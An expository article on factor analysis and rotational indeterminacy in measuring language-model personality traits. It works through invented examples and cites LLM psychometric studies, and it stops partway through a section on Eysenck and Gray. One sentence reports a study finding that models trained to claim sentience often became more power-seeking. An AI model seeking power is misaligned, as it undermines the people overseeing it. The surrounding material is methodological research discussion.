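# Rotational indeterminacy and the measurement of personality and values in language models

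## What does factor analysis do with a language model's answers?

Factor analysis is a statistical method that summarises many correlated measurements with a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to study mental ability and later used it to build personality schemes such as the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Researchers now apply it to large language models and report that these models differ in traits such as planfulness, deference or verbosity. The traits they name are axes of the space that the factors span. Correlations can determine that space but not where its axes lie, a well-known limitation that psychologists call rotational indeterminacy.

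### From a table to a correlation matrix

Factor analysis starts from a table. In the invented example below, each row is a model and each column is a behaviour that raters scored from 1 (rare) to 5 (constant). The columns could instead hold self-reports, which are the models' own answers to questionnaire items.

| Model | Plans first | Checks its work | Adds disclaimers | Declines doubtful requests |
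|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The analyst standardises each column, so that it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and then correlates every column with every other. The result is the correlation matrix R:

| | Plans | Checks | Disclaimers | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
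| Plans | 1 | .83 | .17 | −.09 |
| Checks | .83 | 1 | .17 | −.09 |
| Disclaimers | .17 | .17 | 1 | .91 |
| Declines | −.09 | −.09 | .91 | 1 |

Models that plan also tend to check their work, and models that add disclaimers also tend to decline requests, but the two pairs are only weakly related. All later steps use this second table, which no longer contains the models' average scores. If all six models had scored 5 on planning, that column would have had no variance and would have dropped out. Factor analysis therefore finds only dimensions on which the rows differ, and it misses a behaviour that all the rows share equally, however prominent it is.

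Published tables are much wider. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gave 25 models 300 questions about behaviour typical of such systems, asked each question 30 times, and factor-analysed 240 of the questions. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) coded 27,803 recorded runs in which 80 models worked through tasks step by step, instead of using questionnaires. The rows of a table need not be models, and what they should be is a separate question.

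### The common factor model

The common factor model says how the entries of one row come about:

x = Λξ + ε

Here x is the list of a model's standardised scores on all the items, and ξ (xi) is the shorter list of its positions on the factors. The matrix Λ (lambda) holds the loadings, one row per item and one column per factor, and each loading is the weight with which a factor enters an item. What remains of each item, both measurement error and anything peculiar to that item, goes into ε (epsilon). If these remainders are uncorrelated with the factors and with each other, the model implies a particular correlation matrix:

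R = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

Φ (phi) contains the correlations among the factors, Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns swapped, and Ψ (psi) is a diagonal matrix containing the variance that each item doesn't share with the others. Because Ψ is zero off the diagonal, the factors must account for every correlation between two different items.

Suppose two uncorrelated factors underlie the invented table, and planning and checking each load .9 on the first and .1 on the second. The implied correlation between the two items is .9 × .9 + .1 × .1 = .82, close to the observed .83. Each item's communality, the share of its variance that the factors explain together, is also .82, which leaves .18 for Ψ. Zhao and colleagues use uncorrelated factors, so Φ disappears and R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ, while Contreras lets the factors correlate.

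The equations have a causal interpretation. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* states that factor analysis assumes observed variables correlate because the same latent variables influence them. The algebra does not test this assumption. A common cause would produce a pattern like the one above, but so would two behaviours that developers happen to train together.

### Components and factors

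Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from the same table and is often used in place of factor analysis, but it does not model unobserved causes. Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, defines the principal components as the orthogonal directions of greatest variance in the data and calls the procedure purely algebraic. Each component is a weighted sum of the items, and any table with some variance has a first component. The Personality Project's psychometrics textbook chapter, *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, uses components to describe the relationships between variables and factors to explain them.

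PCA and factor analysis also give different numbers. PCA fits the whole matrix R, including the 1s on its diagonal, so it mixes each item's private variance into the components. If four items all correlate .25 with one another, a single factor with loadings of .5 reproduces these correlations exactly and explains 25% of the variance. The first principal component of the same matrix has loadings of .66 and explains 44%. With 45 such items, the component's loadings fall to .52 and its share to 27%, so the two methods converge as the battery grows. Researchers have disputed how much the difference matters in practice. Velicer and Jackson concluded in 1990 that the two kinds of solution are similar, but Widaman reopened the question in *Common Factor Analysis Versus Principal Component Analysis*.

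Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, ran a PCA on the scores of 50 models on 45 human questionnaires. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%. With that many scores per model, using PCA rather than factor analysis probably inflates the first figure only slightly. The figure describes how the scores vary, and other evidence is needed to show what causes the variation.

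### How many factors

The analyst has to decide how many axes there are before asking where they lie. Most rules for deciding use the eigenvalues of R, which measure how much variance each successive component captures, in units of one item's variance. For the invented table they are 1.97, 1.81, 0.17 and 0.05. In a scree plot, which shows the eigenvalues in descending order, the analyst looks for the point where a steep drop gives way to a flat tail. Here the drop comes after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two axes. An older rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every eigenvalue above 1 and also gives two.

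*Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (Goretzko, Siemund and Sterner, 2023) calls both rules outdated and cites simulation studies in which these rules repeatedly gave the wrong number of dimensions. Preacher and MacCallum warn against a popular routine that combines PCA, the Kaiser criterion and varimax, a standard rule for rotating the axes.

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn published in 1965, estimates how large the eigenvalues would be if the variables were unrelated. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real one, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a factor only while the real eigenvalue exceeds its random counterpart, usually the 95th percentile of the random values. In the invented table, even the first factor fails this test. Random numbers in six rows and four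 columns regularly give a first eigenvalue above 2, so the two-factor pattern could easily be luck. The 47.1% that Plisiecki and colleagues report could not plausibly be luck, since random data of that size would give a first component of about 8%.

Zhao and colleagues compared their data with 500 random datasets and kept two factors for what agents do and four for how they write. Parallel analysis does not always settle how many factors to keep. It pointed to 19 in the data of Contreras, who judged most of them to be small artefacts of method and kept five after comparing solutions with five to nine factors for fit, replicability and ease of interpretation. In a study of model evaluation scores, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), parallel analysis supported five factors for the raw scores and a marginal sixth for the residual scores, and the author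 kept five. Parallel analysis guards only against noise, so researchers must use judgement to leave out real but uninteresting dimensions, such as those that a handful of items with similar wording can produce.

### Exploration, confirmation and fit

Exploratory factor analysis lets every item load on every factor. The analyst chooses the number of factors, extracts them and then rotates the axes until the loadings are easy to read. In confirmatory factor analysis the researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor and fixes the other loadings at zero. If the model cannot reproduce the correlations under those restrictions, it fits badly, which is evidence against it.

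Two measures of fit appear in most reports. Both begin with χ² (chi-squared), which grows with the discrepancy between the observed and the implied correlations, and with the degrees of freedom df, the value one would expect χ² to take if the model were right. For N rows, the root mean square error of approximation is

RMSEA = √( max(χ² − df, 0) / ((N − 1) df) )

Zero is the best possible value, and a common rule of thumb accepts anything below about .08. The comparative fit index (CFI) sets the model's misfit against that of a baseline in which no two items correlate:

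CFI = 1 − max(χ² − df, 0) / max(χ²₀ − df₀, χ² − df, 0)

The subscript 0 marks the baseline. A CFI of 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want .95 or so.

RMSEA and CFI can disagree badly. When Contreras checked the five factors on the second half of the answers, with items still free to load on several factors, the RMSEA was a respectable .072 but the CFI was a poor .646. Together, these values imply that the baseline model, which assumes the items are uncorrelated, would have an RMSEA of only about .12. Most of the items correlate weakly, so even a model without factors has little misfit per degree of freedom, and the five factors remove only part of it. Contreras relies instead on the high similarity of the loadings in the two halves. But both halves come from the same 25 models, so the similarity shows that the measurement is repeatable but is weaker evidence that other models would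 yield the same factors. Refits that left out one developer at a time test this more directly, and they kept at least 90% of the items on their original factor.

Goretzko and colleagues note that a model with serious errors can still have good fit indices if its items are poorly measured, and that fixed cutoffs come from simulations of fairly narrow conditions. They also found that 91.3% of 1,011 confirmatory models in one assessment journal let each item load on only one factor, and they blame this restriction for much of the misfit in the field. Fit indices also can't be used to choose between sets of axes, because every rotation of an exploratory solution implies the same correlations and so has the same CFI and RMSEA.

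Cronbach's alpha is a measure of reliability, the degree to which a total score would come out the same if one could repeat the measurement. For J items it is

α = J/(J − 1) × (sum of the covariances between different items) / (variance of the total score)

Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) explain in *Part II* that alpha is a lower bound to reliability and depends only on the average covariance between items, while information about dimensions lies in how the covariances are distributed. If 20 items form two blocks of ten, with correlations of .5 within a block and zero across blocks, alpha is .86. Many researchers would consider that value satisfactory, even though the total score adds up two unrelated things. Zakariya (2022), in *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research*, lists the belief that a high alpha implies a single construct as a common misconception.

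### What a trait claim adds

None of these statistics shows that a factor is a trait. In psychometrics, a trait usually means an enduring tendency, as opposed to a passing state. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies this usage to language models and treats such constructs as systematic patterns of response, so a trait claim need not involve inner experience. The claim is that a named dimension is stable, distinguishes one model from another, and helps explain what the models do.

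Zhao and colleagues test the first two requirements in three ways, after adjusting for the task and for the software that runs the agent. A feature must give similar averages in two random halves of a model's runs on the same task (a corrected correlation of at least .7). Differences between models must carry over from one task to another (an average correlation of at least .3). At least 10% of the remaining variance must lie between models rather than between runs of one model. Of 318 candidate features, 79 passed all three tests. The last threshold is lenient, since a feature can pass even if 90% of that variance is between runs of the same model. The tests also apply to single features, before any factor exists, so they cannot show which combinations of features deserve a name.

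The explanatory requirement is harder to meet. Contreras's five self-report scales all have an alpha of at least .93, yet their average correlation with human ratings of the same models' behaviour is .09. For guardedness, human raters and a panel of judge models largely agree on which models are cautious (r = .63), but models' self-reported caution correlates at −.14 with the human ratings. The guardedness factor is reliable, but it captures a way of answering questions about oneself. Plisiecki and colleagues similarly link their large first component, which spans questionnaires written to measure quite different human traits, partly to a model's readiness to attribute experiences to itself and partly to socially desirable answering.

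### Three strengths of claim

Studies of language models tend to mix three claims that need different evidence. The weakest, a covariation claim, is that certain behaviours vary together. The correlation matrix is enough to support it for the rows in the table. Covariation can matter a good deal for safety. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used prompts and training to push models towards one trait at a time and measured what happened to the others. They found, in a result that does not depend on factors, that a model trained to claim that it is sentient often became more power-seeking.

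A dimensionality claim is the stronger claim that the behaviours span a space of k dimensions. It depends on the eigenvalues, the rule for choosing k and how well the factor model fits, and it can fail if new language models or items require more dimensions. An axis claim, the strongest of the three, is that particular directions in that space are the traits.

Zhao and colleagues find two functional factors that together explain 78% of the variance in the retained features of what agents do, which supports a claim about dimensionality. They then rotate the axes by varimax, name them "planful" and "deliberate", and attribute 43% of the variance to the first and 35% to the second. Another rotation would explain the same 78% but divide it differently, perhaps between a general tendency to think before acting and a contrast between planning ahead and analysing what has just happened.

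## Why do the data not fix the axes?

Zhao and colleagues could replace their "planful" and "deliberate" axes without worsening the fit because many different sets of loadings produce the same correlations. Rotating the axes changes every item's loadings and every model's position on the factors, but these changes cancel, so the fitted correlations stay the same.

### Four items and two pairs of axes

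Suppose two uncorrelated factors underlie four behaviours of language models. An analyst can draw each behaviour as an arrow whose coordinates are its loadings on the two factors. Suppose also that all four arrows have length .8 and point at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°.

| Item | Angle | Helpfulness | Caution | Elaboration | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers help | 0° | .80 | 0 | .57 | −.57 |
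| Explains at length | 45° | .57 | .57 | .80 | 0 |
| Adds warnings | 90° | 0 | .80 | .57 | .57 |
| Withholds unasked opinions | 135° | −.57 | .57 | 0 | .80 |

Someone who saw only the first pair of loading columns would probably call the factors "helpfulness" and "caution", after the items that load on only one factor. The second pair describes the same four arrows with the axes turned by 45°. There, the items that load on only one factor are explaining at length and withholding opinions, so "elaboration" and "reserve" are equally natural names.

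On the first axes, the fitted correlation between volunteering help and explaining at length is .80 × .57 + 0 × .57 = .45. On the second, it is .57 × .80 + (−.57) × 0 = .45. The fitted correlation between volunteering help and adding warnings is zero on both sets of axes, on the second because .57 × .57 and −.57 × .57 cancel. In general, the fitted correlation between two of these items is .8 × .8 times the cosine of the angle between their arrows, and that angle stays the same when the axes are turned.

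The example assumes that each item's communality (.64) is known. With two factors, an analyst needs at least five items to estimate the communalities as well, but adding items does not determine the angle of rotation.

### The proof

Let T be the matrix that turns the axes. For a turn by an angle α in two dimensions, its rows are (cos α, −sin α) and (sin α, cos α). Any matrix that turns the axes and keeps them perpendicular is orthogonal, which means that TTᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix. The new loadings are ΛT, and so

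(ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

Adding the same Ψ to both sides gives the same correlation matrix R. Rotating the loadings also rotates the factors, since Λξ = (ΛT)(Tᵀξ). Penn State's course notes on factor analysis show that the new factors Tᵀξ meet all the model's assumptions about the original ones: they have mean zero and variance one, and are uncorrelated with each other and with the remainders ε. The assumptions therefore give no reason to prefer the original factors.

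Collecting more data does not help, because the proof applies to the true correlation matrix as much as to an estimate of it. Looking beyond the correlations does not help either if the factors follow a normal distribution. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, show that an orthogonal turn then leaves the entire distribution of the data unchanged, even though it gives each case quite different values on the factors. (Factors with other distributions can leave traces that correlations miss, and some methods exploit this to identify the axes.)

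If the factors may correlate, the analyst can also change the angle between the axes. Peeters (2019), in *Rotational Uniqueness Conditions Under Oblique Factor Correlation Metric*, gives the general form of the argument. For any invertible matrix M,

(ΛM) [M⁻¹Φ(Mᵀ)⁻¹] (ΛM)ᵀ + Ψ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

In the four-item example, one could draw the first axis through "volunteers help" and the second through "explains at length". These axes are 45° apart, so the two factors correlate .71, and the fitted correlation between the two items is .80 × .71 × .80 = .45, as before. "Adds warnings" now has loadings of −.80 and 1.13. A loading can exceed 1 here because loadings on correlated factors are weights, not correlations. This solution is less tidy than the other two, but it fits exactly as well.

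### Counting the freedom

For m uncorrelated factors, T has m² entries. Each column must have length one, which gives m equations, and each pair of columns must be perpendicular, which gives another m(m − 1)/2. That leaves m(m − 1)/2 free angles, which is one for two factors, six for four factors, and fifteen for six factors.

When the factors are allowed to correlate, all m² entries of M are free at first. Setting each factor's variance to one imposes m constraints, which leaves m² − m free parameters. With two factors, each axis can rotate independently. The five correlated self-report factors that Contreras found could therefore vary in 20 independent ways without changing the fit.

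To get a single answer, the analyst has to add as many restrictions as there are free quantities. *When it counts* (2023) credits Anderson and Rubin with the 1956 result that m uncorrelated factors need at least m(m − 1)/2 restrictions on the loadings. The general case needs at least m² − m restrictions, a minimum that Peeters (2026) lists among the model's standard assumptions in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*. According to *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025), researchers in education and psychology usually fix some loadings at zero.

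In the example, setting one loading to zero is enough to fix the axes. If the analyst sets the loading of "volunteers help" on the second factor to zero, the resulting factors are helpfulness and caution. If the analyst does this for "explains at length" instead, they are elaboration and reserve. The data cannot contradict either choice, because a minimal set of restrictions leaves the factor space unchanged and, according to the earlier paper by Peeters, entails a choice of rotation. To test a hypothesis about the axes against the data, the analyst must add restrictions beyond the minimum.

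Fixing zeros also leaves the direction of each axis open. An analyst can reverse the sign of any factor, so that "caution" becomes "boldness", and five factors allow 32 combinations of signs. The order of the factors is also arbitrary. Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, drew 1,000 overlapping random subsets from one large Big Five dataset and factor-analysed each of them. In 449 cases the factors came out in a different order from the first subset. Relabelling fixes both problems, but a script that compares "factor 2" in one study with "factor 2" in another can end up comparing different traits.

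### What a turn changes

Suppose language model X is at (1, 1) on the original factor axes and language model Y is at (1.2, 0), in standard deviations from the average model. Suppose also that an outcome, such as how much users trust a model, correlates .5 with each original factor.

| | Helpfulness | Caution | Elaboration | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Model Y | 1.20 | 0 | .85 | −.85 |
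| Correlation with trust | .50 | .50 | .71 | 0 |

Y leads on helpfulness, but X leads on elaboration by a wide margin. A leaderboard for "the first factor" would therefore reverse, although neither model has changed. The factors predict the same behaviour from X on either pair of axes. X's expected score for explaining at length is .57 × 1 + .57 × 1 = 1.13 on the first pair and .80 × 1.41 = 1.13 on the second. The distance between the two models is also 1.02 on both pairs.

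The findings about trust differ even more. On the original axes, a researcher would report that helpfulness and caution matter equally. On the new axes, trust has a correlation of (.5 + .5)/√2 = .71 with elaboration and (.5 − .5)/√2 = 0 with reserve, so the researcher would report that only elaboration matters. Yet the two pairs of factors predict trust equally well. When factors are uncorrelated, their joint R² (the share of the outcome's variance that they predict) is the sum of the squared correlations, which is .25 + .25 = .50 on the original axes and .50 + 0 = .50 on the new ones.

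This holds for any outcome. If b contains the regression weights on the old factors, then bᵀξ = (Tᵀb)ᵀ(Tᵀξ), so the new factors with weights Tᵀb give identical predictions. It also holds for correlated factors, though their squared correlations with the outcome no longer sum to R². On the slanted axes through "volunteers help" and "explains at length", trust correlates .50 with the first factor and .71 with the second. The squares sum to .75, but the joint R² is still .50 because the two factors are correlated.

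The guarantee covers ordinary regression on all the factors. It fails if the researcher keeps only the first factor, which predicts 25% of the variance in trust when it is helpfulness and 50% when it is elaboration. It also fails for some penalised regressions. The lasso, for example, shrinks the weights by penalising the sum of their absolute values. For the same prediction, this sum is 1.00 on the first axes (.5 + .5) and .71 on the second, so the lasso will generally produce different predictions on the two sets of axes. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squares, which is .50 on both. Orthogonal rotation leaves its predictions unchanged, but oblique rotation can change them.

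Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023) state the general principle in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* that a model that leaves something undetermined can still support a particular use if every equivalent solution gives the same result for that use. This principle sorts the usual results of factor analysis as follows.

| The same under every rotation | Dependent on the rotation |
|---|---|
| Fitted correlations between items, and with them all fit indices | The loading of an item on one factor |
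| The communality of each item | The names that the loadings suggest |
| The factor space and its number of dimensions | The ranking of models on one factor |
| The variance that all the factors explain together | The variance that each factor explains |
| Unpenalised linear prediction from all the factors | The correlation of one factor with an outcome |

The manual for the statistics package SAS states, "Any conclusion that depends on one and only one rotation being correct is invalid." This is right for conclusions based on the correlations alone, but an experiment or other outside evidence could still favour one set of axes. The manual adds that two rotations with different interpretations do not conflict, because they are two views of the same space. They are indeed compatible as descriptions, since it is true both that Y is more helpful than X and that X is more elaborate than Y. A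 problem arises when a study presents helpfulness as a basic trait and elaboration as a mere blend of helpfulness and caution, because another analyst could equally well call helpfulness a blend of elaboration and lack of reserve.

### Why principal components look unique

PCA always gives the same components for the same table, but only because of a convention that each component in turn must capture as much variance as possible. As Jolliffe and Cadima explain in *Principal component analysis* (2016), one can rotate the retained components just like factors, and together they still capture the same variance, though they no longer follow the convention. There is no general reason why a cause of behaviour should lie along the direction of greatest variance.

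Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate principal component analysis with nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component captures 78.8% of the variance and weights all nine measurements in the same direction, so it represents overall size. The second captures 16.7% and contrasts the three length measurements with the six measurements of height and width, so it represents an aspect of shape. "Size" and "shape" are convenient terms, but a palaeontologist could describe the same 95% of the variance equally well with one axis for length and another for height and width.

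In the four-item example, the maximum-variance rule cannot select an axis. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 1.64, 1.64, .36 and .36, so every direction in the factor space captures the same variance. *Seven confluence principles*, a study of methods for calculating atomic charges, notes that when eigenvalues are equal, any rotation within their subspace gives equally good components. In a real sample, sampling error would make the two largest eigenvalues slightly different, and the software would report a first component without any warning.

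The choice of items can also break the tie. Suppose the designer of the battery adds a fifth item, "offers follow-up suggestions", with the same loadings as "volunteers help". The first eigenvalue rises to 2.28, and the first component now points along helpfulness and explains 46% of the variance. If the designer instead adds a second item about explaining, such as "gives worked examples", the first component also explains 46% of the variance but points along elaboration. The language models and the two underlying dimensions are the same in both cases, but the direction of the "main" dimension differs by 45° because of one item.

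The division of variance between factors also depends on the axes. With the extra item, "offers follow-up suggestions", in the battery, the helpfulness factor explains 38% of the variance and the caution factor 26%. On the elaboration and reserve axes, each factor explains 32%, for the same total of 64%. The split that Zhao and colleagues report between "planful" and "deliberate" depends on the choice of axes in the same way.

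The components also depend on how the items are scaled. Jolliffe and Cadima warn that components computed from unstandardised data change with the units of measurement, since an item with a larger variance has more influence on the first component. Standardising gives every item the same weight, but a behaviour with ten items in the battery then counts ten times as much as a behaviour with one.

The first component that Plisiecki and colleagues found in 45 questionnaires captured about four times as much variance as the second. That gap is wider than in the toy example, so the component's direction is probably stable against chance variation for those questionnaires. A different mix of questionnaires could still change it.

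### How closely must two factors agree?

When two studies use the same items, researchers usually compare their factors by Tucker congruence. If xᵢ is the loading of item i on a factor in the first study and yᵢ its loading in the second, then

φ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ yᵢ²)

Lovik and colleagues trace the coefficient to Cyril Burt in 1948 and Ledyard Tucker in 1951. It is the cosine of the angle between the two columns of loadings, and it equals 1 when the columns are proportional.

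The coefficient has a simple meaning when a study has two equally strong factors whose loading columns, a and b, are perpendicular, as in the four-item example. Turning the axes by α replaces a with a cos α + b sin α. The new column is as long as the old one, and its product with a is the squared length of a times cos α. The congruence between the old factor and the new one is therefore

φ = cos α

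Helpfulness and elaboration, which are 45° apart, have a congruence (φ) of .71. Many researchers treat two factors as the same if φ is at least .95, which allows a turn of up to about 18°. A threshold of .90 allows 26°, and .85 allows 32°. Lovik and colleagues describe most of the proposed cutoffs, which range from .80 to .95, as rules of thumb. The .95 cutoff comes from a 2006 study by Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge, who based it on expert judgements of which factors looked alike.

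An 18° turn is enough to change substantive results. Model X overtakes model Y on the first axis after a turn of only 11.3°, when φ is still .98. The factors from two studies could therefore meet a stricter standard than usual for being the same factor, yet rank these two models in opposite orders. How far a factor can turn at a given congruence also depends on the strength of the factors. If one factor explains twice as much variance as the other, a congruence of .95 allows the stronger factor to turn by 25° but the weaker one by only 13°.

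High congruence can also be easy to obtain. Lovik and colleagues cite a 1964 example in which a column of all-positive loadings has a congruence of at least .67 with the original however its entries are shuffled. A general factor on which all items load positively will match other such factors fairly well, almost regardless of the sizes of the individual loadings.

Before comparing two solutions, researchers often rotate one to match the other as closely as possible, a step known as Procrustes rotation. This removes differences in the axes, so a high φ afterwards is evidence only for a shared factor space. Contreras refitted the factors with one developer's models left out each time, then rotated each refit onto the full solution in this way. After rotation, every factor had a congruence of at least .90 in 13 of 17 refits. The lowest value, .611, was for the verbosity factor when OpenAI's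 four models were left out. Because the rotation had already made the match as close as possible, this low value suggests that the factor space itself had changed.

*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of how people phrase requests for advice to language models, tested how much such an alignment contributes. The study had six factors, so the alignment could adjust fifteen angles. Without it, two random halves of the data matched with congruences of .988 to .998, and the alignment added only about .001. The axes were therefore repeatable, but this does not show that they have special status, because the same rotation rule, applied to the same items with nearly the same correlations, should return nearly the same axes either way.

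To measure the congruence to expect from data without structure, the study also shuffled each column of the table separately, which destroys the correlations, and ran the whole procedure again 20 times. The average congruence was .38, and 95% of the values were below .67, but the highest was .974. The study therefore does not call any single value of .97 excellent.

In their most telling check, a stronger language model coded the prompts again by a stricter standard. Parallel analysis again supported six factors, and the lowest congruence between the two main collections of prompts rose from .81 to .97. But two pairs of the original dimensions had merged, and two new dimensions had appeared. The new coding also excluded 7.5% of the prompts and changed the measurements, so the factor space may have shifted along with the axes. They conclude that the number of dimensions is better established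 than the identity of some of the axes.

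## How have psychologists chosen a rotation?

Because every rotation fits equally well, psychologists have had to choose one on other grounds. They have usually preferred the axes that make the loadings easiest to read, and software now applies that preference automatically. Zhao and colleagues obtained their "planful" and "deliberate" axes from varimax, the most common rule of this kind. Psychologists have long disputed whether the most readable axes are the right ones. Several well-known rival theories of personality and emotion differ mainly in where they draw axes through much the same space.

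### Thurstone's simple structure

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, gave the standard answer in *The Vectors of Mind* (1935). He proposed rotating the axes until each test loaded on as few factors as possible, a pattern he called simple structure. By 1947 he had listed requirements for a table of loadings with m factors. Every test should have a loading near zero on at least one factor, and every factor should have at least m loadings near zero. For any two factors, several tests should load on one but not the other, and only a few should load on both.

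Thurstone wanted a rotation to identify real mental abilities as well as simplify the table of loadings. He reasoned that no single test calls on every ability, so a real ability should have zero loadings on many tests, while an arbitrary axis would be unlikely to. This argument has some force. With three uncorrelated factors, an analyst can choose three angles of rotation, which is usually enough to make about three loadings zero. If twenty tests produced thirty near-zero loadings, luck would be a poor explanation.

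The argument assumes that each cause affects only some of the tests. If one cause affected all of them, rotating to simple structure would tend to divide its influence among several factors. This possibility is central to the dispute over general intelligence. The argument also assumes that nobody chose the tests to produce the zero loadings.

Thurstone tried the method on boxes, whose dimensions he knew. Preacher and MacCallum (2003) note in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine* that he let the factors correlate, because a tall box is more likely than a short one to be thick and wide.

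### Rules that a computer can apply

Early analysts turned the axes by hand on graphs, so two people could reach different answers from the same data. Henry Kaiser's varimax rule (1958) replaced their judgement with a quantity to maximise. For p items, with λᵢⱼ the loading of item i on factor j, it is

V = Σⱼ [ (1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ⁴ − ((1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ²)² ]

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings in one column. It is large when a factor has some strong loadings and many near zero, and it is zero when all the loadings are equally strong. Varimax keeps the axes perpendicular.

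Other rules let the factors correlate. Promax starts from the varimax solution and raises each loading to a power, often the fourth, while keeping its sign. This turns loadings of .8 and .3 into .41 and .008, which exaggerates the contrast. Promax then finds correlated axes whose loadings come close to the exaggerated pattern.

Direct quartimin, the best-known rule in the oblimin family, minimises the sum of λᵢⱼ²λᵢₖ² over all items and all pairs of factors, which is zero if every item loads on only one factor. For m factors, geomin takes the m-th root of the product of each item's squared loadings and minimises the sum of these roots over the items. An item with a zero loading on any one factor adds nothing to this sum, even if it loads on several others. (Software adds a small constant to each squared loading.)

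Preacher and MacCallum argue that researchers should nearly always let factors correlate. If the best simple structure has uncorrelated factors, an oblique rotation will be close to an orthogonal one. If it has correlated factors, forcing the axes to be perpendicular distorts the loadings.

Target rotation is Procrustes rotation toward a pattern that the researcher writes down in advance, instead of toward another study's loadings. It can make a theory look better supported than it is. In 1967 John Horn showed that such methods could make even random data appear to fit a theory. *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* (Tuazon, Abubo and Olea, 2025) points out that the results also depend on the exact sizes of the target loadings.

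Their alternative uses the meanings of the questions. A language-processing model measures how similar each pair of questions is in meaning, and the rotation is chosen to give similar questions similar loadings. This may well produce factors that are easier to name. But an analyst who uses this method can't cite the match between factors and meanings as independent support, because the method was designed to produce that match.

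### Varimax on the four items

In the earlier example, four behaviours of language models had arrows of length .8 at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. One pair of axes gave helpfulness and caution, and a turn of 45° gave elaboration and reserve. Varimax gives no basis for choosing between these pairs, or any pair in between, because V is .102 at every angle. When the axes turn, increases in some items' contributions to V are cancelled by decreases in others'.

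Now suppose the designer of the questionnaire had left out "explains at length" (45°) and "withholds unasked opinions" (135°). For the two remaining items, with their loadings taken as known, a turn of the axes by α gives

V = .205 cos²(2α)

V is .205 on the original axes and zero after a turn of 45°, where both items load equally on both factors. Varimax therefore returns helpfulness and caution. If the designer instead drops "volunteers help" and "adds warnings", the cosine in its formula becomes a sine, V peaks at 45°, and varimax returns elaboration and reserve. Each shortened questionnaire has perfect simple structure, although the language models and the two-dimensional space are the same for both.

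A less drastic selection of items can also decide the result, and with it the names of both factors. If the designer keeps all four items and adds one more, "offers follow-up suggestions", with the same loadings as "volunteers help", V is .115 on the helpfulness and caution axes and .082 on the others.

Geomin gives a different result when all four items are present. With perpendicular axes and no added constant, its value is .64 on either named pair of axes and .91 halfway between them. It therefore narrows the choice to two solutions but gives no basis for choosing between them. In a real sample, small chance differences would break the tie, and an analyst who ran the program once would see only one of the two.

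### Simple structure and the choice of items

Questionnaire designers often select items as the example does, trying out a large pool and keeping those that load on one factor rather than two. Later users therefore find simple structure in the finished questionnaire.

Pettersson and Turkheimer (2010), in *Item selection, evaluation, and simple structure in personality data*, examined how much of the structure such selection might explain. They analysed self-reports on a relatively unselected set of trait words and on a carefully constructed questionnaire, and compared both with simulated data that had either strong or weak simple structure. The unselected words showed little evidence of simple structure, while the questionnaire showed a moderate amount.

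Much of the structure they did find, in both sets, came from a strong dimension of positive versus negative evaluation. People who describe themselves favourably tend to accept flattering words and reject unflattering ones, whatever else the words mean. This can make items cluster even if no trait underlies them. Evaluation is probably not the only source of structure, since items rewritten in more neutral language still give roughly the usual five factors.

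The number of factors may depend on selection too. *Principled failure to detect a five-factor structure* applies PCA to the individual items of a standard Big Five questionnaire and finds no systematic tendency towards five components without top-down selection. Both results weaken Thurstone's inference from zeros to causes, because the designer of a questionnaire may have produced its zeros, but neither shows that the Big Five are useless descriptions.

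### Eysenck and Gray

Hans Eysenck, who worked in London, described temperament by two uncorrelated dimensions, extraversion and neuroticism. In 1970 Jeffrey Gray proposed turning them by 45°. Gray's anxiety axis runs from stable extraverts to neurotic introverts, and his impulsivity axis from stable introverts to neurotic extraverts. With E and N for Eysenck's two scores,

anxiety = (N − E)/√2 and impulsivity = (N + E)/√2

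Later versions reduced the rotation to about 30°, which put anxiety closer to neuroticism and impulsivity closer to extraversion. For two equally strong factors, a 30° rotation gives a congruence of .87 between each original factor and its rotated counterpart. Two studies whose axes differed by this much would count as having found the same factors under the most lenient of the usual cutoffs.

Both men looked to biology to choose between the axes. Eysenck held that introverts have a more aroused cortex than extraverts and therefore avoid strong stimulation and learn conditioned responses more easily. He cited evidence that sedatives make people behave more like extraverts and stimulants make them behave more like introverts. He attributed neuroticism to a more reactive emotional system.

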